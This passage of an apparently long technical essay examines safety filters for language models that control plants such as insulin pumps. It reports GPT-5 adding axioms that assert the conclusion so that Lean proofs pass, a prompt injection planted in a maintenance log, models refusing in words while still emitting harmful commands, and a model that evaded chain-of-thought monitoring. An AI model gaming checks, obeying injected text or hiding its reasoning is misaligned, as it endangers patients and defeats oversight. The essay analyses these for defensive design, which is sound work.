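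One requirement concerns a spacecraft that navigates with two modules. It must use a weighted average of their angles "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". In shortened form, the experts' formula and GPT-4o's are

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{dual} \rightarrow (\text{average}\ \mathbf{U}\ (\text{single} \lor \text{GPS})))$$

$$\mathbf{G}\,((\text{dual} \land \neg\,\text{single} \land \neg\,\text{GPS}) \rightarrow \text{average}) .$$

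If the "dual" signal drops out before either event has happened, the experts' formula still requires the average, but GPT-4o's requires nothing. The same mistake on the water tank would be easy to overlook. Suppose the inlet must stay shut after an alarm unless an operator resets it. A formula modelled on GPT-4o's keeps the inlet shut only while the alarm is sounding and nobody has pressed reset, so if the alarm stops without a reset, the inlet may open.

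The experts' formula is also questionable, because its "until" requires one of the two events to happen eventually, whereas the English sentence allows the averaging to continue forever. Two annotators had translated each requirement independently, and a senior engineer had reviewed the results.

Newer models do better, though their errors remain uneven. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 software requirements to six models, five times each. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. But on one short requirement, which allows a manual override except under two named conditions, the six models together were right only 17 per cent of the time. A typical answer was

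$$\mathbf{G}\,((a \land \neg e \land \neg h) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,p),$$

where $a$ means that the automatic mode is active, $e$ and $h$ are the two exceptional conditions, and $p$ means that the override is permitted. The formula permits the override when neither condition holds and places no restriction on it when one does. A rule that a pump may deliver extra insulin except when glucose is below 90 mg/dL could go wrong in the same way. The filter would then have permission to deliver above 90 and no prohibition below it.

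A model that writes both the formula and its proof can also assume too much. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and had them write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. When the models translated and proved in a single pass, they usually reported failure rather than force a proof. Kim and colleagues then split the work into two stages, fixing the translation in the first and requiring a proof from it in the second. GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, and more than half of these asserted the conclusion.

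A comparison of the two stages exposes such additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never made them, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start. One problem had a premise about winning at a place and a conclusion about winning at an event held there. The model wrote the premise as if it were about the event, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. The proof was valid and consistent, and errors of this kind escaped the study's checks, including a language model used as a judge. In a control loop, the equivalent would be a model that understates the disturbances in order to prove its controller safe. Engineers can prevent this by setting the rules and the plant model themselves and rejecting any proof that changes them.

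### Catching a wrong rule

A language model can make fewer translation errors when it does less of the translating. Ma and colleagues had the model break each requirement into a tree of conditions and time words, then used conventional code to assemble the formula. This raised the share of correct translations from 43.8 to 88.4 per cent, with 13 of the 112 still wrong. Control systems have many requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within 5 seconds, but the test set left these out because the logic they used cannot express them.

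Those figures come from runs without human review, though Ma and colleagues strongly recommend such review for safety-critical requirements. Their software draws the tree as a diagram for an engineer to inspect. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest pairing each formula with a plain-language explanation and a timeline, and advise particular care with "if–then" formulas. Their experiment measured how often the models were right, but not how many errors a reviewer would catch. The slip with "until" suggests that expert review misses some errors.

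Sometimes the English sentence has no single correct translation. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean in the same step, in the next step or at some later time. Their software checks whether a set of formulas can all hold together and identifies any that conflict. This catches some mistranslations, but it misses a wrong rule that doesn't contradict any other rule.

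A better way to settle an ambiguity is to ask about a specific case. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that does this when translating statements about program code into formulas. A language model writes several candidate formulas. Monty has each one translated back into English, compares the translation with the original clause by clause, and discards poor matches. If two plausible candidates remain, it finds a case on which they disagree and asks the programmer which outcome is right. For the tank, an engineer who doesn't know temporal logic could answer a question such as "The alarm has stopped by itself and nobody has pressed reset. May the inlet open?"

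With a fairly small model, Monty raised the share of returned formulas that were correct from 75 to 91.6 per cent on one dataset and from 64 to 85 per cent on another. A program that had the correct formula answered in place of the programmer, so the answers were never wrong. The statements were also about Java data structures, not control rules.

When an exact translation is out of reach, an engineer can still try to keep any error on the safe side. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) brackets the intended rule between stronger and weaker versions. A language model writes a pool of candidate formulas, and conventional software sorts them by logical strength. The search starts with the strictest candidate. At each step, a language model judges repeatedly whether the extra situations allowed by the next, weaker formula still comply with the original sentence, and the search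 moves on only if a majority of the answers is yes. A wrong "no" leaves the filter with a rule that is stricter than necessary. The software assumes, without checking, that the strictest candidate is adequate. If it is, only a wrong "yes" can produce a rule that is too weak.

One of their cases shows why a simple vote among candidates is risky. A rule for Amazon's cloud service requires all methods in a certain component to have logging enabled. Ten translations of this rule fell into four groups. The largest group accepted a component with no methods, because a statement about every item in an empty list is true, but Amazon treats such a component as a violation. A dosing rule can have the same flaw. "Deliver insulin only if every reading in the last 15 minutes is above 100" permits a dose when a failed sensor has produced no readings.

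Acar and Goldweber tested 64 cloud-safety rules, and the candidate translations disagreed on 20 of them. The table shows how four methods of choosing among the candidates did on those 20.

| Method | Matched the expert's rule | Too strict but safe | Unsafe | No rule accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketing | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest group wins | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
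| Model judges each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row used the same model and type of question as bracketing but left out the step-by-step comparison, so the comparison seems to be what helped. But zero unsafe rules in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a further 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, and there may have been more, because they inspected only cases a language model had flagged. The mathematical guarantee requires every "yes" from the model to be correct. The same model also wrote the candidates, so its answers could repeat its own misreading.

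The filter can enforce a stricter rule than intended without causing danger, but the proof must not rely on an assumption that is stronger than the truth. For example, the assumed maximum disturbance must not be smaller than the largest disturbance that can actually occur.

Engineers who write the formulas themselves avoid a model's translation errors, but they can still leave out a rule. The safety layer in Sarkar's insulin controller limits the dose and the insulin on board, and accounts for how fast glucose is changing. But a model that withholds insulin all day while glucose stays at 350 mg/dL doesn't break limits of this type.

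A proof checks the system only against the rules that exist, so it can't reveal a missing rule. Engineers have to look for gaps in other ways, such as working through possible accidents or simulating unusual days, and each new rule covers only the hazards somebody thought of.

### The measurements

A filter works from an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the plant's state, not from the state $x$ itself. If the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the filter can remain safe by admitting only commands that are safe for every state the plant might be in:

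$$\hat{K}(\hat{x}) = \bigcap_{|x - \hat{x}| \leq \varepsilon} K(x) .$$

This is how the 1 cm gauge error lowered the tank's cut-off from 96 to 95 cm. The proof does not cover errors larger than $\varepsilon$, and an invented input can be off by much more than that.

Take the patient with a glucose level of 195 mg/dL and 2.5 units of insulin on board, for whom the forecast rule cut a proposed 6 units to zero. Suppose the model now reports that the patient has just eaten 60 g of carbohydrate, which would raise glucose by 300 mg/dL. With the meal included, the largest permitted dose is

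$$\frac{195 + 300 - 70}{50} - 2.5 = 6 .$$

The filter passes the full 6 units. If nobody has eaten, the true forecast is

$$195 - 50 \times 8.5 = -230 ,$$

so the dose could kill the patient. The rule and the arithmetic are both correct, and the filter has applied them exactly as the proof requires.

Whether this happens depends on where the filter gets its information about meals. If it reads the meal from the model's reply, the same hallucination can produce both the dose and its justification. If it reads a log that the patient fills in, it finds no meal and blocks the dose. A filter should therefore take its inputs from sensors and records that the model cannot change. A later update can easily undo this separation. For example, if patients can tell the model about meals and the model enters them in the log, the log is no longer independent of the model, even though the filter is unchanged.

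An independent log can still be wrong if a patient announces dinner and then doesn't eat it. A more cautious filter would ignore announcements and count only the measured rise in glucose. Once a real meal had raised the forecast by 100 mg/dL, the rule would allow 2 units, and after the full 300 mg/dL it would have allowed all 6. This protects against meals that are announced but not eaten, but it delays some of the insulin for real meals, so glucose climbs higher after every one.

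Even a working sensor can give an out-of-date reading. Continuous glucose sensors measure the fluid under the skin, where glucose lags the blood level by several minutes. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the reading is 10 minutes behind, the reading is 20 mg/dL too high, and the forecast rule permits 0.4 units too much insulin. The filter can allow for this by subtracting the largest error the delay could cause, which is 30 mg/dL if glucose can fall by at most 3 mg/dL a minute. But the filter then withholds 0.6 units even when glucose is steady and the reading is right.

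Faults are harder to allow for because they have no natural size limit. If the tank's gauge drifts until it reads 4 cm too low, it shows 95 when the level is 99, and one more minute of filling makes the tank overflow. Three separate gauges help, because the middle reading stays within the normal error when any one gauge fails. They don't help if the same cause, such as foam on the water, affects two gauges in the same direction. Software can also look for readings that make no physical sense, such as a level that hasn't changed after ten minutes of filling. When it finds one, the filter should treat the level as unknown and keep the inlet shut.

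An attacker can produce errors that look plausible. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots that language models direct, including prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an attacker might add a line to a maintenance log instructing the model to ignore the level limit. This could change the model's proposal, but the invariance proof holds for any proposal, so the tank remains safe as long as the attacker can't reach the filter's rules or measurements. An attacker who falsifies the gauge reading gives both the model and the filter false data, and one who can send commands directly to the valve bypasses both. The proof assumes that ordinary computer security protects those connections.

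Huang and colleagues also describe attacks in which the model refuses a harmful order in words but still generates the commands to carry it out. This doesn't affect a filter that tests the commands, but a monitor that read only the model's text would detect only the refusal. Even with an intact filter, an attacker who controls the model can choose the worst command the filter allows at every step, such as withholding insulin all day.

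### The plant model

The filter uses a function $f$ and a set of disturbances $W$ to predict a command's effect. Some errors in these are easy to correct for. If the tank's open inlet can raise the level by 3 cm a minute instead of the assumed 2, lowering the cut-off from 95 to 94 cm makes the proof valid again.

For other errors, no margin is enough. Suppose a second pipe, which the filter doesn't control, adds 1 cm a minute. The gauge reads 95 and the true level is 96. The filter lets the inlet open, and the level rises to 99. The filter then keeps the inlet shut, but the level reaches 100 a minute later, and the tank overflows a minute after that. A lower cut-off would only delay this, because no command available to the filter stops the level from rising. The tank needs a drain, or a valve on the second pipe. When engineers enlarge $W$, they therefore have to check again that an invariant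 set exists.

The set $W$ can also be too small because the plant has changed since the engineers measured it. Pipes clog, catalysts lose their effect, and exercise or illness alters a person's response to insulin. Assuming a wider range of behaviour covers more of these changes but reduces performance. The table shows this trade-off for a patient with glucose at 320 mg/dL and no insulin on board, using the forecast rule with a lower limit of 70. Each row assumes a different maximum drop in glucose per unit of insulin.

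| Largest effect allowed for (mg/dL per unit) | Largest permitted dose (units) | Final glucose if the true effect is 50 | Final glucose if the true effect is 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 70 | below zero |
| 60 | 4.2 | 112 | 8 |
| 75 | 3.3 | 153 | 70 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 195 | 133 |

A filter designed for an effect of 50 gives the typical patient as much insulin as is safe, but it would be lethal for someone whose response has risen to 75. A filter designed for 100 protects both patients but leaves the typical one with a blood glucose of 195 mg/dL. No setting is best for both patients, and the proof does not help to choose one, because in every row it holds for patients whose response is within the range the filter allows for.

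An engineer can make the filter less restrictive by using recent data to narrow the estimated range of the patient's response. If the last week's data suggest an effect between 45 and 55, the filter can permit almost the full 5 units. But if a long run this afternoon has raised the effect to 75, the true value is outside that range, and the filter detects the change only after glucose has started to fall too far.

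Software can also test the plant model during operation by comparing each prediction with the next measurement. Suppose the tank is half full with the inlet shut, and the second pipe is adding its 1 cm a minute. Because the gauge can be off by 1 cm either way, two readings may differ by 2 cm when the level hasn't moved. The level must rise by more than 4 cm, which takes five minutes, before the software is certain to detect a larger difference. That leaves plenty of time to raise an alarm if the tank is half full, but the tank at 96 cm overflows in the third minute.

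### The timing

A language model may take seconds to reply, and the plant keeps changing in the meantime. Phan and colleagues' rover travels at up to 0.8 metres a second and needs 0.2 metres to stop. Suppose it is moving at top speed and measures 1.3 metres to a wall. This measurement is sent to a language model, whose reply, "continue", arrives 1.5 seconds later. If the filter checks the command against the measurement in the prompt, the command passes, because 1.3 metres is well above the 0.41 metres at which the fallback takes over. But the rover has since travelled 1.2 metres, so it is 0.1 metres from the wall and can no longer avoid it.

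The command has to be safe for the state in which the actuator carries it out. For the rover, the distance to the obstacle when the sensor measures it must satisfy

$$d \;\geq\; \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\tau + r ,$$

where $\tau$ is the time from the measurement to the moment the brakes act, and $r$ is a reserve for other errors. If the filter takes a new measurement just before it checks the command, $\tau$ covers only the filter and the brakes, however long the model took. It then needs to be short and to have a known upper limit. The slowest check that Hafez and colleagues timed took 0.22 seconds, which at the rover's top speed would add 18 cm to the required distance. Simple rules are much faster, and Dantas and colleagues cite a monitor for software agents that takes milliseconds for each one.

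A new measurement isn't enough if the filter runs only when the model replies. In the example, the rover would already be too close to the wall when the check began. The filter needs its own clock so that it can act while the model is still working. At 0.8 metres a second, the rover goes from 1.3 to 0.41 metres from the wall in about 1.1 seconds. If the model hasn't replied by that deadline, the fallback controller brakes. The deadline changes at every step with the plant's state, so a good average response time is little evidence of safety.

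Early warnings can give the model more time. Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard, the monitor that estimates the probability of a future violation, gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead in autonomous driving, without false alarms. A designer who wants to rely on the extra time needs to know the shortest warning, not the longest.

Delays can also make two commands unsafe together when each would be safe alone. Suppose a patient has a glucose level of 320 mg/dL and no insulin on board, so the forecast rule permits 5 units. The model is slow to answer, and the pump's software sends the request again. Both replies then arrive, each proposing 3 units. If the filter checks each against the state in its prompt, both pass, and the patient's glucose is forecast to fall to 20 mg/dL. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. If the filter instead adds the first dose to the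 insulin on board before it checks the second, it cuts the second to 2 units and the forecast stays at 70 mg/dL. The filter should therefore handle commands one at a time, update the state after each, and discard replies to outdated requests.

The proof for the tank also assumes that the filter runs a check every minute, but the filter can miss a cycle. If its software freezes just after it has opened the inlet at a true level of 96 cm, the water reaches the brim in two minutes and overflows in the third. An actuator that stops unless the command is renewed removes this danger. For example, the filter can send "open for 60 seconds" to a valve with a timer. This has the same effect as "open" while everything works, but the inlet shuts by itself if no further command arrives. This method suits plants that are safe when the actuator stops. A vehicle on a motorway or a reactor that requires constant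 cooling needs a fallback controller that keeps acting.

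## Whether the model's explanation can serve as a safety check

None of the filters described so far uses the model's explanation, so they ignore a possible warning sign. For example, if the model proposes a dose of insulin and explains that "glucose is falling", the dose is suspect whatever its size. But an explanation can be right in some ways and wrong in others, so a check that tests only one of them may miss errors in the rest.

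An explanation agrees with the data if its statements about the plant are true. It agrees with the command if the reasons it gives would justify that command. It is faithful if it states the factors that determined the model's output. Any one of these properties can hold without the other two. In the table, the patient's glucose is 195 mg/dL and rising. The third column gives the real cause of the dose, which nobody can see in practice.

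| Explanation | Dose | What determined the dose | Only property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Glucose is rising, so you need insulin." | 0 units | The time of day in the prompt | Agrees with the data |
| "Glucose is falling, so you need no insulin." | 0 units | The time of day in the prompt | Agrees with the command |
| "Glucose is falling, so you need insulin." | 2 units | A misread trend and a mistaken rule that insulin raises glucose | Faithful |

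An explanation can be true and support the proposed action without reflecting why the model proposed it. Suppose the model writes "Glucose is rising, so you need insulin" and proposes 2 units, but only because the previous dose in the prompt was 2 units. The explanation is true and fits the dose, and the dose may also be right. But when glucose is falling tomorrow, the model will propose 2 units again, and no one could predict that from today's explanation.

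### Comparing the words with the numbers

Conventional code can test the first two properties. It extracts the claims from the explanation, compares them with the measurements, and checks whether they support the sign and size of the command. For example, "glucose is falling rapidly" might mean a fall of more than 2 mg/dL a minute. If the last two readings, five minutes apart, are 150 and 138, glucose is falling by 2.4 mg/dL a minute and the claim is true. A rapid fall is a reason to give no extra insulin, so if the model proposes 3 units, the command contradicts the explanation and the fallback controller takes over.

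Extraction is the step most likely to fail, since a search for "falling" also matches "glucose is no longer falling". A second language model would handle such sentences better but could misread others. The engineer can avoid the problem by making the model fill in fixed fields for the trend, the insulin on board and the last meal. The code then tests those fields, but the patient reads the free text, which may not match them.

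LLM-T1D, the insulin controller from the first section, includes a detector of this kind. Sarkar describes a lightweight algorithm that looks for a large divergence between the dose and its context, such as a massive dose accompanied by the words "glucose is falling rapidly". When it finds one, the system drops the recommendation, returns to a pre-programmed background rate of insulin and alerts a person. Sarkar does not explain how the algorithm extracts claims or how large a divergence has to be, and reports no tests of it. For the detector, Sarkar cites LoRA, which is a method for fine-tuning large models with less compute, not for detecting anomalies.

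In Sarkar's example, the explanation contradicts the dose, which makes the error easy to catch. Errors are harder to catch when the explanation fits the dose. For example, a model might propose 3 units for a patient whose glucose is 85 mg/dL and falling. If the explanation is "glucose is rising", only a comparison with the sensor exposes the error. If the explanation is an invented meal, sensor readings can't yet disprove it, so the wrong dose passes unless the detector has its own record of meals.

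A dose can also be dangerous when the explanation is entirely true. For example, the model might propose 6 units and explain, "Glucose is 195 and rising, with 2.5 units still active, so you need a correction." This describes the patient accurately and is consistent with a positive dose, but 6 units is far too large. Only a calculation like the forecast rule's shows that, and the rule doesn't need the explanation.

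The comparison is more useful for commands that are safe but wrong (class 4), which safety filters miss. If a model writes "glucose is rising quickly after dinner and no insulin is active" and then orders no insulin, the mismatch suggests that it has wrongly failed to act. The background insulin rate won't cover the dinner, so the alert matters more than the fallback here.

The detector also rejects good doses when the model gives bad reasons for them. Engineers can accept this as long as a mismatch only blocks commands and a match never relaxes a limit. If the fallback command also has to pass the safety filter, the invariance proof holds no matter how badly the detector works.

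Sarkar's plan for a practical version would make the detector harder to use. A small model would choose the doses, and a phone could generate the explanations separately and asynchronously. The pump might then deliver a dose before its explanation is ready.

### How Sarkar evaluated the explanations

Sarkar tested the models on 100 randomised scenarios and reports that, in a human evaluation, over 90 per cent of the explanations were consistent with the sensor data and with good practice in diabetes education. Sarkar does not state how many people rated the explanations, what their qualifications were, or whether they were independent of the project. Also missing are the rating criteria, the agreement between raters, and any account of the explanations that failed. If one in ten explanations failed in daily use, a controller that makes 288 decisions a day would produce about 29 faulty ones.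 However, ordinary decisions may be easier to explain than the test scenarios, which Sarkar calls highly complex.

The slides for an earlier workshop presentation, Sarkar (2025), *Explainable Insulin Pump Control with LLMs for Type 1 Diabetes*, call the explanations "Clinician-Verified". They support this with an enthusiastic quotation from one unnamed clinician but give no figures.

Even a well-documented evaluation of this kind would cover only the first two properties, because a rater can compare an explanation with the readings and with the dose but cannot see what produced the dose.

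One published example suggests that the raters may have missed errors in the first property too. The model receives a current glucose of 165 mg/dL, the trend label "falling", 1.5 units of insulin on board, and a glucose history of 150, 130, 200. It delivers no insulin, and its explanation is that glucose is falling fast. The evaluation printed beneath the example calls this explanation "outstanding".

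Whether glucose was really falling depends on the order of the history, which the paper does not state. Another example has a current glucose of 195, the label "rising" and a history of 180, 165, 150. That makes sense if the newest reading comes first, because glucose then climbed steadily from 150 to 195. In the same order, the readings in the 165 example run

$$200 \to 130 \to 150 \to 165 ,$$

so glucose had dropped sharply but was now rising. If the oldest reading comes first, they run

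$$150 \to 130 \to 200 \to 165 ,$$

and "falling" is correct. Either way, glucose changes by 70 mg/dL between two neighbouring readings, which ought to have made a rater look twice.

If the newest reading does come first, the model's explanation may be faithful, because the model may have relied on the label "falling" in its prompt and ignored the numbers. The error would then be in the conventional code that wrote the prompt, or in how Sarkar prepared the example. A detector has to calculate the trend from the raw readings, because comparing the explanation with the label would reveal no mismatch.

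The zero dose is defensible in either order. For the simplified patient, whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, the 1.5 active units would bring glucose down to 90. The model's advice is more questionable. It suggests that the last dose may have been slightly too strong and recommends a snack of 10 to 15 g of carbohydrate if the fall continues. In the simplified patient, that snack raises glucose by 50 to 75 mg/dL. The safety filter checks only what the pump delivers, so it does not check advice that the patient carries out.

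### Whether stated reasoning reveals the real cause

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a justification written afterwards, a trace can influence the answer. Researchers test whether a trace shows the real cause of the answer by changing something in the prompt and observing the effect.

In the most common test, the researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this form of hint. If the model switches its answer to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

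*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews these tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that biased prompts swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned the bias. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

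Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend partly on the scoring method, since three automatic methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

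By a keyword count in the same study, about 87.5 per cent of the traces acknowledged the influence, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in their answers, though short answers also leave out much else. The reason makes little difference to a patient, because the text beside the dose is the answer, not the trace.

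These hints appear in the user's message, while a controller receives its readings through software. Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026). They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with evidence of the user's preference. The evidence appeared in either the user's message or a software tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how many had a trace that stated the decision to follow it.

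In all 15 models, the share was lower when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in a message, and lower still when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Asking the models to name their sources narrowed the gap in seven models. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points.

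The study concerned opinions about refugees, which are very different from insulin doses, and it did not test whether the trace caused the answer. But these models disclosed the least when they received raw data through software, which is how they would receive a glucose feed.

A correct answer isn't evidence of faithful reasoning either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 questions from a medical licensing exam and found that correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between faithfulness and correctness. LLM-T1D's dosing results in simulation therefore don't show that its explanations are faithful.

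Other researchers think this evidence makes explanations look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint, and can mention a hint that had no influence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations help another model predict what the first will do. They helped for every model in the main test, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, which is useful to an engineer but leaves most of the errors uncorrected.

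Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models can keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. These findings give little reason to expect faithful explanations from LLM-T1D, because its training rewards the model for reproducing the doses of another controller, which gives no reasons. Sarkar also describes each reply as an "action-rationale sequence", which suggests that the dose comes first. If so, the stated reason cannot have produced the dose, because a language model writes from left to right.

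Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment on medical questions in which Afolabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps one at a time and counted a step as causal only if the answer changed. For an insulin controller, an engineer could keep the current glucose at 165 and supply first a rising history, then a falling one. If the dose stays the same, an explanation that cites the trend is not faithful. The engineer has to repeat each query because explanations, like answers, can vary from run to run (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). The result describes the model's usual behaviour but can't show what determined a particular dose.

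### What developers say about reasoning traces

The companies that build the largest models check traces for misbehaviour, but some have become less confident in them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has written that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". The Stack quotes his colleague Tomek Korbak as saying that such monitoring "has no good substitute now".

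Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. They distinguish three problems: a justification made up after the answer, text that helps the model calculate without describing the calculation, and text that contains a hidden code. Each requires a different test, and none of the three companies reports a comprehensive set of tests. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible. Anthropic's scores still show some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models.

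Most of this work concerns a model that conceals sabotage, and OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. An insulin controller is more likely to make an unintentional error. Davies and Bearman report a finding more relevant to that case, which is that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without writing any reasoning. If a model can choose a dose without written reasoning, the reasoning it does write may have little to do with the dose.

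### Who reads the explanation, and how critically

An explanation can help a person catch an error even if it doesn't faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. If the model writes "you have just eaten 60 g of carbohydrate", a patient who has eaten nothing knows that something is wrong. A plant operator who can see that a valve is shut could reject a command that assumes it is open. For this to prevent harm, the system has to show the claim before it acts and wait for an answer. That is practical for an occasional large dose but not for 288 decisions a day, some of them while the patient is asleep.

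Explanations also help engineers find faults. If a log stored each explanation with the readings and the command, an engineer could search it for cases like the 165 mg/dL example and check whether the software had reversed the glucose history. Investigators can use traces in the same way after an accident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, monitoring of their reasoning was not running. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes this monitoring would probably have caught the activity.

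The benefit of operator review depends on how critically people read. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system didn't flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when the correction took extra effort.

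Professionals may be less susceptible to automation bias. Of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found the bias and four did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. But a patient at home judging a dose may be more like the online workers than the experts.

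*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how the type of explanation affects people who can't check an answer themselves. High-school graduates judged a model's answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The middle column of figures was calculated from the published scores.

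| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures only weakly support this for wrong answers. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 2, and one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the increases for wrong answers could easily be chance. Wrong answers also made up the largest share of accepted answers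 in the group that saw no explanation. Arguments on both sides look the most promising, but participants who saw them still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the system's output was easier than doing the task alone. This favours short explanations built from facts the reader can check, such as the time and size of a meal, over a persuasive paragraph about insulin sensitivity. The research also supports asking people to decide before they see the recommendation. A pump could display the question "Have you eaten since six o'clock?" before it shows the dose, so that the patient's answer doesn't just repeat the model's claim.

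Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, list three countermeasures to automation bias: recording how often people override the system, displaying its confidence, and deliberately slowing the user down. They know of no one who has applied these in endocrinology. They also found no randomised evaluation of a large general-purpose model in any diabetes workflow in the literature they reviewed, which runs to December 2025.

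## Insulin delivery: the evidence so far

Insulin delivery is the main medical test case for language models in a control loop. The controller acts only every few minutes, so it can wait for a slow model. Dosing is still difficult because injected insulin can take up to six hours to absorb and cannot be removed. A controller that waits until glucose has risen doses late, while one that anticipates a meal may overdose a patient who doesn't eat. In *GlucOS* (2024), which describes an insulin controller with formally verified parts, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues point out that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days.

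Researchers can also test insulin controllers in simulation, without risk to anyone. The UVA/Padova simulator models adults, adolescents and children with type 1 diabetes, and in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments. The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The American Diabetes Association recommends at least 70 per cent of time in range and less than 4 per cent below 70 mg/dL. All the simulated results below are limited because the virtual patients' physiology stays fixed, whereas a real person can become much more sensitive to insulin while jogging.

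### LLM-T1D: an expert copied into a language model

LLM-T1D, the controller from the first section, learned its dosing from another program. Sarkar first trained an expert by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the next glucose value $g$:

$$R = \begin{cases} -15000 & \text{if } g \leq 39, \\ 10\,(100 - r(g)) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad r(g) = 10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)\big]^2 .$$

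The risk $r$ is zero at about 112 mg/dL, about 8 at both 70 and 180, and about 22 at both 50 and 250. A reading 20 mg/dL below the range therefore scores about the same as one 70 mg/dL above it. The expert also learns to predict glucose, and it simulates roughly the next half hour before choosing a dose.

Sarkar then ran the expert on virtual patients, wrote each situation and dose as text, and trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to produce the expert's dose from the text. This method, called distillation, has a weakness that the paper criticises in rival methods. A small error by the model changes the patient's later state, which leads to situations the expert's records don't cover, where the model's errors grow. LLM-T1D also learns from the expert's records, and Sarkar describes no step that corrects for this drift.

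The safety filter has two main rules. The first caps total insulin on board by reducing any dose that would push it above the patient's maximum. The second is a lockout that sets any extra dose to zero, leaving only the background rate running, when glucose is low and falling quickly, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute.

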